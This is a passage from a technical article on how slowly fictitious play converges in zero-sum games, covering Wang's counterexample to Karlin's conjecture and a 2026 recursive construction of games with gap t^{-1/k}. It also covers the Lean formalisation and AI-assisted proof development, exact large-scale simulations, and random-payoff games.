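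Wang assumes this choice "without loss of generality", but it matters. If both players open with some other action, they never use the setup action, because it loses to every other action and its score drops below zero and keeps falling. The scores in $u$ then never enter the game. The players are in the nine-action game with different starting scores, and the proof doesn't show how fast the gap shrinks from there. Convergence may be just as slow, but that would need its own proof. The same is true if only one player opens with the setup action, in which case the two players' counts also differ.

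Rock in block 2 strictly dominates the setup action, earning more against each of the opponent's ten actions. A player who looked at the payoff matrix before the first round would therefore have no reason to open with the setup action. Fictitious play still allows it, because players only have to best-respond to past play, and there is no past play in the first round.

Whether the first round is an exception to "regardless" depends partly on how fictitious play is defined. Daskalakis and Pan let players choose their first actions arbitrarily and compute best responses only from round 2. Under that definition, the first action is a starting point rather than a tie, and Wang's statement is correct for one particular starting point. Abernethy and colleagues state this condition explicitly, as "a prescribed common initial action". They note that the count vectors could equally start with one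 play of the setup action already recorded.

Wang's matrix fully refutes the conjecture for a fixed tie-breaking order. The setup action is number 1 in the matrix, so both players open with it under the rule "lowest number first". Under "highest number first", numbering the actions in reverse has the same effect. The two players may even use different orders, as long as both orders put the setup action first. An order that puts another action first might still give faster convergence in this same matrix.

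The following extension to random tie-breaking is an inference from Wang's theorem, not a result in the paper. Suppose each player independently chooses the first action uniformly at random from the ten available. Both choose the setup action with probability 1/100. No ties occur after that, so the rest of the run is deterministic and slow. Therefore, with probability at least 1/100, the gap is eventually larger than $C/\sqrt t$ for any constant $C$.

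The average gap over many such runs is also too large. The gap is never negative, so the other 99 cases in 100 cannot cancel the slow ones, and the average is at least about $0.0037\,t^{-1/3}$ for large $t$. The random form of the conjecture is therefore false whether it refers to every run, almost every run or the average. The weaker claim that most runs in every game converge at the square-root rate could still be true. Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random tie-breaking are consistent with it, but they used identity matrices and random payoffs. In a game like Wang's, a few dozen random runs could easily all miss the slow path.

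## Extending rock-paper-scissors step by step to reach any slower rate

Wang's game has a duality gap of order $t^{-1/3}$, which left open whether a game without ties could be slower still. In their 2026 paper, Abernethy and colleagues prove that it can, and that no power of $t$ is the slowest. For every whole number $k\ge2$ they construct a symmetric game with

$$n_k=(k+1)^2-5$$

actions per player, in which the gap is of order exactly $t^{-1/k}$. As in Wang's game, both players have to open with a particular setup action. From round 2 on, the best response is always unique.

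| $k$ | Actions per player | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | $t^{-1/2}$ |
| 3 | 11 | $t^{-1/3}$ |
| 4 | 20 | $t^{-1/4}$ |
| 5 | 31 | $t^{-1/5}$ |
| 6 | 44 | $t^{-1/6}$ |
| 7 | 59 | $t^{-1/7}$ |
| 8 | 76 | $t^{-1/8}$ |

The game for $k=2$ is the four-action version of rock-paper-scissors, which converges at Karlin's rate. Every game with $k \geq 3$ is a counterexample to the conjecture.

The new theorem shows that the conjecture can't be saved by replacing the exponent 1/2 with a smaller one, such as 1/3, a possibility Wang's result had left open. A weaker conjecture of this kind would say that the gap is at most $C_A\,t^{-\gamma}$ in every game, for some fixed $\gamma>0$. But if $k$ is a whole number larger than $1/\gamma$, then $t^{-1/k}$ shrinks more slowly than $t^{-\gamma}$, so the $k$-th game eventually breaks the bound, whatever its constant. For $\gamma=0.1$, $k=11$ is enough, and that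 game has 139 actions.

Daskalakis and Pan had already ruled out a universal exponent for adversarial tie-breaking. These games also rule one out for a fixed order that puts the setup action first, and for the average gap under random tie-breaking. The random case follows from the argument given for Wang's game, because both players open with the setup action with probability $1/n_k^2$. Robinson's bound guarantees that each game still converges at some polynomial rate, but the exponent has to depend on the game.

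### From the square root to the cube root

Each step of the recursive construction starts from a game with a gap of order $t^{-1/k}$ and adds new actions without changing the existing payoffs, which slows the rate to $t^{-1/(k+1)}$.

The recursion begins with ordinary rock-paper-scissors, with fractional starting scores that prevent ties. In phase $q$ the players use rock for $3q+5$ rounds, paper for $3q+6$ and scissors for $3q+7$. The phase lasts $9q+18$ rounds and raises the score height by exactly 1. When it begins, rock leads, scissors is 1/3 of a point behind and paper is

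$$3q+\tfrac{14}{3}$$

points behind. The number of the phase therefore shows up only in how far paper trails rock. As in Wang's game, bringing the scores closer together again makes the next phases short, even if all three scores stay high.

The enlarged game does this at regular intervals. In outer phase $q$, the players go through $q$ phases of rock-paper-scissors, numbered $q$ to $2q-1$, which together are called a bundle. A reset then restores the score differences that phase $q+1$ begins with, and the next bundle starts from there.

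| Outer phase | Phases in the bundle | First and last run | Rounds in the bundle | Rise in height | Points paper must regain on rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 14 and 22 | 162 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 7 | 17 and 28 | 270 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 35 and 64 | 1,485 | 10 | 27 |
| 100 | 100 to 199 | 305 and 604 | 136,350 | 100 | 297 |

(The actual game starts at a much larger $q$, because several inequalities in the proof hold only from some point on. Small numbers show the pattern just as well.)

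The bundle of outer phase 10 ends where phase 20 of rock-paper-scissors would begin, with paper $64\tfrac23$ points behind rock. The next bundle has to begin with phase 11, where paper is only $37\tfrac23$ points behind. The difference is the 27 points in the table. Without a reset, the players would continue with phase 20, and the height would keep growing like a square root.

The rate follows by adding up. The bundle in outer phase $q$ lasts $13.5\,(q^2+q)$ rounds and raises the height by $q$. The reset takes a further number of rounds of order $q^2$, and moving into it raises the height by a constant $c$ between 0 and 1. Over the first $q$ outer phases, the height therefore grows to about $q^2/2$, while the number of rounds is of order $q^3$. Hence

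$$\mathrm{Gap}=\frac{2H}{t}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{q^2}{q^3}\right)=\Theta\!\left(\frac1q\right)=\Theta(t^{-1/3}).$$

The length of the resets affects only the constant. If they took no time, the gap would be about $0.367\,t^{-1/3}$, with the same constant as in Wang's game. Wang needs no separate resets, because play in two of the blocks restores the scores in the third.

### Bundles at every order

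The calculation is the same for larger $k$. Suppose that phase $\sigma$ of the old game begins at a height of about $h\sigma^{k-1}$ and lasts about $L\sigma^{k-1}$ rounds. For rock-paper-scissors, $k=2$, $h=1$ and $L=9$. In outer phase $q$ the players go through the old phases numbered $\tau q$ to $2\tau q-1$, where $\tau$ is a whole number that stays fixed throughout the step. In the first step $\tau$ is 1, but later steps may need a larger value to make all run lengths whole numbers.

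The bundle then lasts about

$$\frac{L\,\tau^k(2^k-1)}{k}\,q^k$$

rounds, and it raises the height by about $h\,\tau^{k-1}(2^{k-1}-1)\,q^{k-1}$. Adding up these rises gives the height at the start of outer phase $q$:

$$\frac{h\,\tau^{k-1}(2^{k-1}-1)}{k}\,q^k .$$

Every power of $q$ has gone up by one.

| | Old game | Enlarged game |
|---|---|---|
| Height at the start of phase $q$ | order $q^{k-1}$ | order $q^k$ |
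| Rounds in phase $q$ | order $q^{k-1}$ | order $q^k$ |
| Rounds before phase $q$ | order $q^k$ | order $q^{k+1}$ |
| Gap at that time | $1/q$, or $t^{-1/k}$ | $1/q$, or $t^{-1/(k+1)}$ |

The gap at the start of phase $q$ is of order $1/q$ in every game of the family. What changes is how many rounds it takes to get there. The theorem even gives the leading constant: for large $t$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}\approx 2h\left(\frac{L}{k}\right)^{-(k-1)/k}t^{-1/k}.$$

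With $k=2$, $h=1$ and $L=9$, this is $2\sqrt2/(3\sqrt t)$, the value found earlier for the four-action game. As in Wang's game, it holds in every late round, not only between phases.

In Daskalakis and Pan's construction, the players also keep restarting a smaller game, but they do it by choosing among tied actions. Without ties, a payoff matrix fixed in advance has to produce the right order of play in infinitely many phases, each longer than the last, and most of the proof deals with this requirement.

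### The endpoint action

Each step adds one endpoint action, which the players use exactly once per outer phase, right after the bundle. Its score must stay below the height throughout the bundle and move ahead at the end.

In the first step, the endpoint action earns 0 against rock, −2 against paper and 2 against scissors, while rock earns 0, −1 and 1. Each phase of rock-paper-scissors has one more round of scissors than of paper, so in each phase rock gains 1 point and the endpoint action gains 2. If the endpoint action starts the bundle $q-\delta$ points behind rock, for a small $\delta>0$, it is $\delta$ points ahead after $q$ phases.

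It must not get ahead in the middle of a phase either. Suppose that $p$ rounds of paper and $s$ rounds of scissors remain in the bundle. Then

$$\text{endpoint score}=\text{rock's score}+\delta-(s-p).$$

Until the last round of the bundle ends, $s-p$ is at least 1. The endpoint action is therefore at least $1-\delta$ points behind rock, and rock is never above the height.

The general rule has the same form. Let $b$ be the old action that leads at the start of every phase, which in rock-paper-scissors is rock. The endpoint action gets the payoffs of $b$ plus a row of corrections $v$, chosen so that they add up to 1 over any complete phase. If the vector $z$ lists the rounds of each old action that remain in the bundle, the difference between the endpoint score and the score of $b$ is $\delta-vz$. Abernethy and colleagues require that, before the end of the bundle,

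$$H-u_b+vz\;\ge\;\delta_0,$$

where $H$ is the height of the old game, $u_b$ is the score of $b$ and $\delta_0$ is a positive constant larger than $\delta$. The endpoint action is then at least $\delta_0-\delta$ below the height until the bundle ends.

For rock-paper-scissors, the corrections are $v=(0,-1,1)$. Later steps need only a correction of 1 against the old game's endpoint action and 0 against all others, because every phase of the old game ends with a single play of that action.

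Because the game is symmetric, these payoffs also determine what happens when the players use the endpoint action. In the first step, that one round leaves rock's score unchanged, adds 2 to paper's and subtracts 2 from scissors's. The table shows outer phase 3 for the example values $\delta=1/4$ and $c=1/2$. Scores are measured from the height at the start of the bundle.

| Moment | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Endpoint action |
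|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the bundle | 0 | −13.67 | −0.33 | −2.75 |
| After phase 3 | 1 | −15.67 | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| After phase 4 | 2 | −17.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| After phase 5 | 3 | −19.67 | 2.67 | 3.25 |
| After one play of the endpoint action | 3 | −17.67 | 0.67 | 3.25 |
| After the reset | 3.5 | −13.17 | 3.17 | −0.25 |

After the reset, paper is 16.67 points behind rock, as it is at the start of phase 4. The endpoint action is 3.75 points behind, the right distance for a bundle of four phases.

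### The reset actions

The single play of the endpoint action raises the first reset action to a score $c$ above the old game's final height. From then on the reset actions take turns in a fixed order and the height stays constant until the reset is over. (At this stage the construction still allows ties between one reset action and the next, and a fixed order of priority resolves them.)

A step from $k$ to $k+1$ adds $2(k+1)$ reset actions, so the first step adds six. Half of them come early in the order and half come late. Their payoffs follow a simple pattern of signs:

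- A round on an early reset action lowers the scores of all the old actions and of the endpoint action. A round on a late reset action raises them.
- Every reset action beats the ones before it in the order. While the players use one of them, the scores of its predecessors fall and those of its successors rise, until the next one catches up.

The reset lowers the old scores before raising them. If the late actions came first, some old score could rise above the reset actions' scores and end the reset too soon. With this order, every old score approaches its target from below, and $b$ draws level only in the last round, after which the next bundle begins.

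Symmetry reverses the payoffs between old and reset actions. Each round of the bundle raises the scores of the early reset actions and lowers those of the late ones. The late ones are not a problem, since they start the bundle no higher than $b$ and then fall. But the early ones keep rising and might take the lead before the bundle ends.

To exclude this, Abernethy and colleagues work backwards from the end of the bundle. Suppose that an early reset action gains at least $\varepsilon$ points in every round of the bundle. With $R$ rounds to go, its score is at least $\varepsilon R$ below its final value. The height is also below its final value, but in every game of the family it is lower by at most

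$$\varepsilon R+(k-1),$$

provided that $q$ is large enough. So if the reset action ends the bundle more than $k-1$ points below the height, it was below the height all along.

In rock-paper-scissors, one phase raises the height by 1, so the extra $k-1=1$ covers the phase in progress. Later phases are so long that even a tiny gain of $\varepsilon$ per round adds up to at least the increase in height. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, every phase from the 10th on lasts at least 108 rounds, so the reset action gains at least 1.08 points while the height rises by 1.

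The reset needs on the order of $q^k$ rounds because the bundle is that long and each of its rounds pushes the reset actions' scores in the same direction. Only rounds on the reset actions can reverse these changes, and each of those rounds changes a score by a bounded amount.

### Two equations for the same payoffs

The reset must end with exactly the right scores in every outer phase, so the signs alone are not enough. Let $P$ be the block of payoffs that the old actions and the endpoint action earn against the reset actions. If the vector $m$ gives the number of rounds of each reset action in outer phase $q$, the reset changes the old scores by $Pm$. If $x$ gives the number of rounds of each old action and of the endpoint action, then by symmetry those rounds change the reset actions' scores by $-P^\top x$. Both changes are prescribed, so $P$ must satisfy two conditions at once.

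All these quantities depend on $q$, while the payoffs must be the same in every phase. The way out is to write each of them as a polynomial in $q$ and to match coefficients, as Wang did. The paper collects the coefficients in tables, with one row per action. For the first step, the columns stand for multiples of 1, of $q$ and of $q(q-1)/2$. The rows below belong to rock, paper, scissors and the endpoint action:

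$$X=\begin{pmatrix}0&8&9\\0&9&9\\0&10&9\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
D=\begin{pmatrix}c&0&0\\c-5&3&0\\c+2&0&0\\c-1&-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The table $X$ gives the rounds played. Its first row shows that the bundle contains $8q+9q(q-1)/2$ rounds of rock. For $q=3$ this is 51 rounds, with 14, 17 and 20 in the three phases. The table $D$ gives the changes that the reset must produce. For instance, paper must gain $3q-5+c$ points, which is 4.5 in the example above. Since $q(q-1)/2$ is always a whole number, whole-number coefficients guarantee whole numbers of rounds.

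Let $M$ be the corresponding table for the lengths of the reset runs, and let $Q$ be the table of the amounts by which the bundle and the endpoint action must lower the reset actions' scores. (These amounts are negative for the early ones, which rise.) The two conditions become

$$PM=D,\qquad P^\top X=Q .$$

In the first step $P$ has four rows and six columns, so there are 24 unknown payoffs. The equations number 12 and 18, or 30 in all, which looks like too many. But they overlap, because both determine the product $X^\top PM$. The first gives $X^\top D$ and the second gives $Q^\top M$, so a solution can exist only if

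$$X^\top D=Q^\top M .$$

Abernethy and colleagues prove that the compatibility condition is also sufficient when $X$ and $M$ each have linearly independent columns. In the first step, the condition makes 9 of the 30 equations redundant. The remaining 21 equations constrain 24 payoffs, which leaves some freedom to get the signs right.

The run lengths of the reset also have to be chosen. They must be positive whole numbers that satisfy the compatibility condition, and the resulting payoffs must be negative for all the early reset actions and positive for all the late ones. Each group has $k+1$ actions because run lengths of degree $k$ have $k+1$ coefficients. With $k+1$ independent polynomials in each group, the equations have a solution with the required signs. The paper does not claim that this many actions are necessary.

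Wang found a suitable matrix for one game by computer search. A recursion needs a solution at every step, so here a general argument replaces the search. This argument leads to larger payoffs, which are already enormous for $k=3$.

The two equations ensure only that the totals are right, and would hold even if the players used the actions in a different order. The proof therefore also compares the scores of all actions at every stage of an outer phase, to check that each planned run consists of best responses.

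### Moving the phase boundary

To serve as the old game in the next step, the enlarged game must have phases that begin with a fixed leading action. There must also be a way to count the remaining phases for the next endpoint action.

Ordering each phase as a bundle, then the endpoint action, then a reset creates a counting problem. The players use the endpoint action once per phase, which makes it a convenient counter, but its last play in a larger bundle would come before the final reset. No plays would remain during that reset, although the larger bundle would not be over.

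The remedy is to divide the same sequence of plays at different points. Write $U_q$ for the bundle of outer phase $q$ together with the endpoint action's single round, and $R_q$ for the reset that follows. The players go through $U_q,R_q,U_{q+1},R_{q+1},\dots$ in any case. Instead of starting a new phase before each $U$, the construction starts one before each $R$:

$$U_q\;\;\underbrace{R_q\;U_{q+1}}_{\text{phase }q}\;\;\underbrace{R_{q+1}\;U_{q+2}}_{\text{phase }q+1}\;\cdots$$

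The plays stay the same, but every phase now begins with the first reset action, which becomes the leading action $b$ of the next step, and ends with its only play of the endpoint action. Until that last round, exactly one play of the endpoint action remains in the phase, so the condition on $H-u_b+vz$ holds with $\delta_0=1$.

For example, the step from $k=3$ to $k=4$ adds a new endpoint action with almost the same payoffs as the first of the previous step's six reset actions. Across the eleven-action game's ten lasting actions, the only difference is that the new action earns 1 point more against the old endpoint action. The new action therefore gains one point per phase on the leading action and overtakes it when the bundle ends.

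The enlarged game must also keep the other properties. The starting heights and run lengths must again be polynomials in $q$, and the bound on the remaining rise in height must hold again, with its constant larger by 1. The signs of the payoffs can be chosen if certain polynomials are combinations of the old actions' round counts with a positive weight on every action. The authors use the remaining freedom in each step to make the enlarged game satisfy this algebraic condition too.

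### Ties, the first round and the number of actions

The construction so far assumes starting scores that did not come from earlier play and a fixed priority order for breaking ties. A final step removes both assumptions after the recursion reaches the desired $k$.

All payoffs and starting scores are fractions, so they have a common denominator $N$. In every round, any two scores therefore differ by a multiple of $1/N$. Abernethy and colleagues add small permanent bonuses to the starting scores, much like Wang's offsets, so that the action with priority wins every tie. Any two bonuses differ by less than $1/(4N)$, so they never reverse a strict lead.

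The setup action then supplies the starting scores, bonuses included, as in Wang's game.

The step from $j$ to $j+1$ adds one endpoint action and $2(j+1)$ reset actions, or $2j+3$ in total. The steps up to $k$ therefore add $7+9+\dots+(2k+1)$ actions. The odd numbers from 1 to $2k+1$ sum to $(k+1)^2$, and leaving out 1, 3 and 5 gives $(k+1)^2-9$. With the three actions of rock-paper-scissors and the setup action, the total is $(k+1)^2-5$.

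The eleven-action game, for instance, consists of three original actions, one endpoint action, six reset actions and the setup action.

Each step keeps only one copy of the old game, so the construction needs only 116 actions at $k=10$. Wang's game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and a recursion that tripled the old game at every step would need at least $3^9=19{,}683$ actions by then.

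### A smaller game with the same rate

The general construction uses eleven actions for the rate $t^{-1/3}$, one more than Wang used, so it does not use the fewest actions possible. The same paper reports a seven-action game with a gap of order $t^{-1/3}$. Six of its actions recur forever, and the seventh is a setup action.

The recursion can start from these six actions instead of rock-paper-scissors. Every later game then has four fewer actions, or $(k+1)^2-9$ in total, which is 16 for $k=4$ and 27 for $k=5$. The main proof still uses rock-paper-scissors because the argument is simpler. The authors do not claim that seven actions is the minimum. Among square games, Robinson's bound rules out the rate $t^{-1/3}$ only up to size 2-by-2, so smaller examples could exist.

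### How the exponent depends on the number of actions

Solving $n=(k+1)^2-5$ for $k$ gives the exponent of the gap in terms of the number of actions:

$$\frac1k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n+5}-1}.$$

The exponent shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for an $n$-by-$n$ game, compared with $1/(2n-2)$ in Robinson's general bound and $1/n$ in Daskalakis and Pan's runs on the identity matrix.

| Actions per player | New games, no ties after round 1 | Identity matrix, hostile ties | Robinson's bound |
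|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1/3 | 1/11 | 1/20 |
| 20 | 1/4 | 1/20 | 1/38 |
| 44 | 1/6 | 1/44 | 1/86 |
| 116 | 1/10 | 1/116 | 1/230 |

Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes $10^{10}$ rounds in the new game with 116 actions and $10^{116}$ rounds on an identity matrix of the same size with hostile tie-breaking. Robinson's bound allows up to $10^{230}$ rounds for games of this size. Halving the exponent requires about four times as many actions in the new family, but only twice as many on the identity matrix.

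The reason is that going from $1/k$ to $1/(k+1)$ takes $2k+3$ more actions here, but only one more on the identity matrix. A recursion of this kind could bring the exponent down to order $1/n$ without ties only if the number of actions added at each step stayed bounded. That seems to require a reset with a fixed number of actions, however many coefficients the run lengths have. No one has found such a reset or shown that it is impossible, so the worst case for a fixed tie-breaking order lies between the two exponents.

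### The formal proof and the use of AI

The proof has dozens of pages of polynomial identities and inequalities, where a mistake would be easy to miss. The authors also wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

The Lean formalisation covers the whole construction from rock-paper-scissors, including the recursive step and the conversion into ordinary fictitious play with all counts at zero and a common setup action. It proves that every later best response is unique. It also proves more than the order of the gap, showing that the gap divided by $t^{-1/k}$ tends to a positive constant as $t$ runs through all whole numbers, with a relative error of order $t^{-1/k}$. The proofs use only Lean's standard axioms. The seven-action game is outside the scope the paper gives for the formalisation.

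Abernethy and colleagues developed the construction in exchanges with AI models. They used two versions of ChatGPT, 5.6 Sol and 6 Astra, and an early version of Gemini 4 Pro that was still internal. The work began in summer 2026 and first produced a single game with a gap of order $t^{-1/4}$. Further exchanges with ChatGPT helped turn this game into the recursive family, and Gemini then helped simplify the construction and the proof. ChatGPT also helped with the writing and the Lean code. The authors state that they verified and simplified the results themselves, and take full responsibility for them.

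While preparing the paper, they learned that the Cogentic team at Google had obtained a similar result using an internal Gemini model. They do not give the rate in that result or the size of the games it uses. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) describes Cogentic as a system of several AI agents built by Google Research and Google DeepMind. On November 25, Google published six papers, including work on game theory, that the system had written with no human involvement beyond the initial prompt.

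## How large the slow games are, and whether ordinary games behave like them

An exponent describes a game only after enough rounds, and the games from the 2026 paper need far more rounds than any computer could play one at a time. Abernethy and colleagues print the eleven-action matrix for $k=3$ in full and give constants and run lengths up to $k=6$, so the number of rounds needed can be calculated.

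### Payoffs from $10^{-23}$ to 3 million

The payoffs in the eleven-action game differ enormously in size:

| Payoffs between | Size |
|---|---|
| the setup action and the other ten | 1 to 3.0 million |
| rock, paper, scissors and the endpoint action | 1 or 2, where not zero |
| the endpoint action and the reset actions | about 7.5 |
| rock, paper or scissors and the reset actions | about 0.074 |
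| early and late reset actions | about $6.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| two early or two late reset actions | about $9.2\times10^{-24}$ |

These sizes come from how the proof chooses its parameters. To guarantee that the payoffs have the right signs, the proof multiplies the lengths of the reset runs by a large factor, which is 524,288 for $k=3$. The tests for a suitable factor are sufficient but stricter than they need to be. The paper describes the large numbers as "not a proved necessity" for this rate. Wang's ten-action game has the same rate and a largest payoff of only about 80, so the large numbers are not necessary.

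The same procedure gives even bigger numbers for larger $k$. If all payoffs are written over a common denominator, the largest numerator has 320 digits for $k=4$ and 1,914 digits for $k=5$. The paper does not claim that these sizes are necessary either.

### When the slower rate becomes visible

The gap scales with the payoffs, so the table uses matrices divided by their largest payoff. The constant is the number in front of $t^{-1/k}$.

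| $k$ | Actions | Constant | Rounds in the first outer phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.108 | 27 |
| 3 | 11 | $3.2\times10^{-11}$ | about $9\times10^{12}$ |
| 4 | 20 | $1.7\times10^{-56}$ | about $10^{67}$ |
| 5 | 31 | $1.4\times10^{-316}$ | about $10^{351}$ |
| 6 | 44 | $8.1\times10^{-1596}$ | about $10^{1742}$ |

(The phase length for $k=3$ is a calculation from the simulation described below, which covered 250,000 outer phases in $1.7\times10^{22}$ rounds.)

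The game with $k=3$ converges more slowly than the one with $k=2$, so its gap must eventually be the larger of the two. Setting the two laws equal gives the time at which this happens:

$$t=\left(\frac{0.10844}{3.2223\times10^{-11}}\right)^{6}\approx1.5\times10^{57}.$$

This is calculated from the published constants and does not appear in the paper. At a billion rounds per second, it would take more than $10^{40}$ years. By then both gaps would be about $3\times10^{-30}$ of the largest payoff.

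The constant for $k=3$ is so small because of the resets and the scaling. If the resets took no time, it would be about 0.367 before scaling. But the resets take up all but about one round in 233,000, which lowers it to about $10^{-4}$. Scaling by the largest payoff, which belongs to an action that the players use only once, then divides it by 3 million. Scaling by the largest payoff among the other actions instead would put the crossing after about $10^{29}$ rounds, which is still too many to run.

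The eleven-action game converges very quickly at first. After the setup round, the players begin a reset that lasts about nine trillion rounds. During this reset, the score height stays equal to the largest payoff in the matrix, apart from the tiny bonuses that prevent ties, so the scaled gap is almost exactly $2/t$. By the end of the reset, the gap is about $2\times10^{-13}$, compared with about $3.5\times10^{-8}$ in the four-action game after the same number of rounds.

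The slow rate appears much sooner in Wang's game. Its scaled gap overtakes that of the four-action game after about 150 million rounds, which an ordinary computer can simulate. The time the slow rate takes to appear therefore differs by a factor of about $10^{49}$ between the two games with rate $t^{-1/3}$.

### Simulating $10^{1935}$ rounds exactly

Abernethy and colleagues still simulated their games, by grouping rounds. While each player repeats one action, every score changes by a fixed amount per round, so the program can calculate when another action's score will overtake the highest and add all the rounds before then in one step.

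In the four-action game, for example, multiplying all scores by 36 after the setup round gives 313 for rock, 36 for paper and 299 for scissors. Each round of rock adds 36 to paper's score and subtracts 36 from that of scissors. Paper needs 277 points to catch rock, and $277/36\approx7.7$, so it takes the lead after 8 rounds. The program adds 8 to the count of rock, updates the scores to 313, 324 and 11, and repeats the calculation for paper.

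For $k=2$ and $k=3$ the program also groups whole cycles of rock, paper and scissors. Each run is three rounds longer than the run of the same action one cycle earlier, so the leader's margin over any rival is a quadratic function of the cycle number. The program accepts a group of cycles only if every margin stays positive throughout. The largest group had 251,733 cycles for $k=3$ and about 1.1 trillion for $k=2$.

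For $k=4$ to $k=6$, even this would take too long. The program instead proposes entire outer phases, with all the smaller phases inside them, and checks the margins as polynomials in several variables. It writes each polynomial as a weighted average of fixed coefficients, with nonnegative weights, so the polynomial is positive if all the coefficients are. If a coefficient were negative, the proposed plays could still be correct, but the program would need another check before accepting them.

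All of this requires exact whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers have only about 16 significant digits. In the eleven-action game the scores start as high as 3 million, and some plays change a score by only $9\times10^{-24}$, a change the computer would round away. Storing the matrix would also be a problem, because the rounding error in a payoff of 0.074 can be more than 700,000 times the smallest payoff. For larger $k$, some of the numbers exceed the largest value the 64-bit format can hold, about $10^{308}$.

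| $k$ | Rounds simulated | Complete outer phases | Relative excess over the predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $5.3\times10^{34}$ | $1.1\times10^{17}$ | $5.7\times10^{-17}$ |
| 3 | $1.7\times10^{22}$ | 250,000 | $5.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 4 | $6.4\times10^{88}$ | $5.3\times10^{11}$ | $1.7\times10^{-11}$ |
| 5 | $7.7\times10^{412}$ | $3.6\times10^{48}$ | $3.6\times10^{-15}$ |
| 6 | $6.1\times10^{1935}$ | $3.4\times10^{176}$ | $8.7\times10^{-19}$ |

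The predicted gaps use constants calculated from the construction, not fitted to the simulation, so the close match is a check on the matrices and the formula. The run for $k=3$ ended earlier than the others because it used the simpler grouping method and stopped after two million steps. Its scaled gap was only about $10^{-18}$ at the end, and the four-action game's gap would be over 600,000 times larger at that time.

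### Games with random payoffs

The constructions show that slow games exist, but a payoff matrix from an application is unlikely to look like one of them. Games with random payoffs are often used to represent ordinary games. If the payoffs are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, two actions almost surely never tie after round 1, so the strong and weak forms of the conjecture differ only in how the players choose their first actions.

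In their 2014 simulations, Daskalakis and Pan drew payoffs uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They wrote that the results suggested "a quadratic rate of convergence", which in context means Karlin's rate. They left a rigorous study to future work.

The 2019 runs by Abernethy and colleagues with normally distributed payoffs support the same conclusion, and Markakis and Santorinaios describe ordinary fictitious play as converging at this rate in practice.

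The table gives Lazarsfeld and colleagues' figures for several sizes of game. Each entry is the total regret after 10,000 rounds with random tie-breaking, averaged over 100 random starting strategies.

| Actions per player | Random payoffs | Identity matrix | Rock-paper-scissors cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93 | 154 | 235 |
| 25 | 137 | 162 | 242 |
| 50 | 176 | 167 | 243 |

Dividing the regret in the table by 10,000, the number of rounds, gives the gap, which is about 0.018 for the random 50-by-50 games. Dividing it by 100, the square root of the number of rounds, gives the factor in front of $1/\sqrt t$ if the square-root rate holds. For random payoffs this factor nearly doubles from 15 to 50 actions, so larger games may need more rounds to reach the same gap even if the exponent is the same. The table covers only one point in time, so it can't establish the exponent alone, but the paper's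 plots for 15 and 25 actions show regret growing roughly like $\sqrt T$.

Ten thousand rounds are also too few to rule out a slower rate, since even Wang's game looks no slower than Karlin's rate until about round 36,000.

### What theory says about random and perturbed games

No one has proved Karlin's rate for random games in general. Lazarsfeld and colleagues note that there is no known regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for ordinary fictitious play on random matrices, and in June 2026 Markakis and Santorinaios still described the conjecture as open for random games. Robinson's bound applies, but for a 10-by-10 game it guarantees only a convergence rate of $t^{-1/18}$.

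Random games with an entry that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row are an easy exception. With continuous payoffs, this entry is almost surely the only equilibrium, and a player who deviates from it alone does strictly worse. The players' frequencies must converge to it, and once they are close enough, both players choose it forever. The numerator of the gap then stops growing, so the gap falls like $1/t$. But few large games have such an entry. The probability for a random $n$-by-$n$ game is $(n!)^2/(2n-1)!$, which is 2/3 for two actions, 0.3 for three and about 0.0001 for ten.

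The slow games depend on exact equations between their payoffs, which a random matrix satisfies with probability zero. This makes it plausible that random games are faster but does not prove it, since a game could be slow without satisfying those equations.

Wang's proof does not settle whether the game stays slow if its payoffs change slightly, because the proof relies on the scores returning to exactly the right values. Phase 100 lasts about 1.14 million rounds, so an error of one millionth in a payoff would move a score by more than a point during the phase if it affected that score in every round. The next block leads by only 1/27 of a point when it takes over, so the change of blocks would come at the wrong time. The players might then drift back towards the same pattern or leave it. Independent errors in the payoffs would also break the game's symmetry, so the two players might stop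 choosing the same actions.

Smoothed analysis is a way to study such questions. It adds a small amount of random noise to the payoffs of an arbitrary matrix and examines how long an algorithm takes on the result. Ioannis Anagnostides and Tuomas Sandholm applied it to zero-sum games with Gaussian noise in *Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games* (2024), but their results concern certain gradient-based algorithms, not fictitious play. Markakis and Santorinaios suggest a similar analysis for their almost greedy version, starting with the game-dependent number $\kappa_A$ that they could not bound.

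### What the exponent means for someone using the algorithm

Someone running fictitious play can decide when to stop without knowing the exponent, because they can compute the duality gap from the scores after every round, and a small gap shows that the current strategies are good enough. Abernethy and colleagues also point out, when comparing their own games, that a slow exponent doesn't imply a large gap at any particular time.

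The exponent matters for predicting how much longer a run will take. In Wang's game the gap is 0.0130 after 63,523 rounds. Extrapolating from there at the square-root rate gives a gap of about 0.000017 after 36 billion rounds, but the actual gap is about 0.00011, more than six times as large. The counterexamples also show that no square-root bound holds for every game, so one can't use such a bound to choose the number of rounds in advance. A regularised method can provide that kind of guarantee because its regret bound holds for every payoff matrix.
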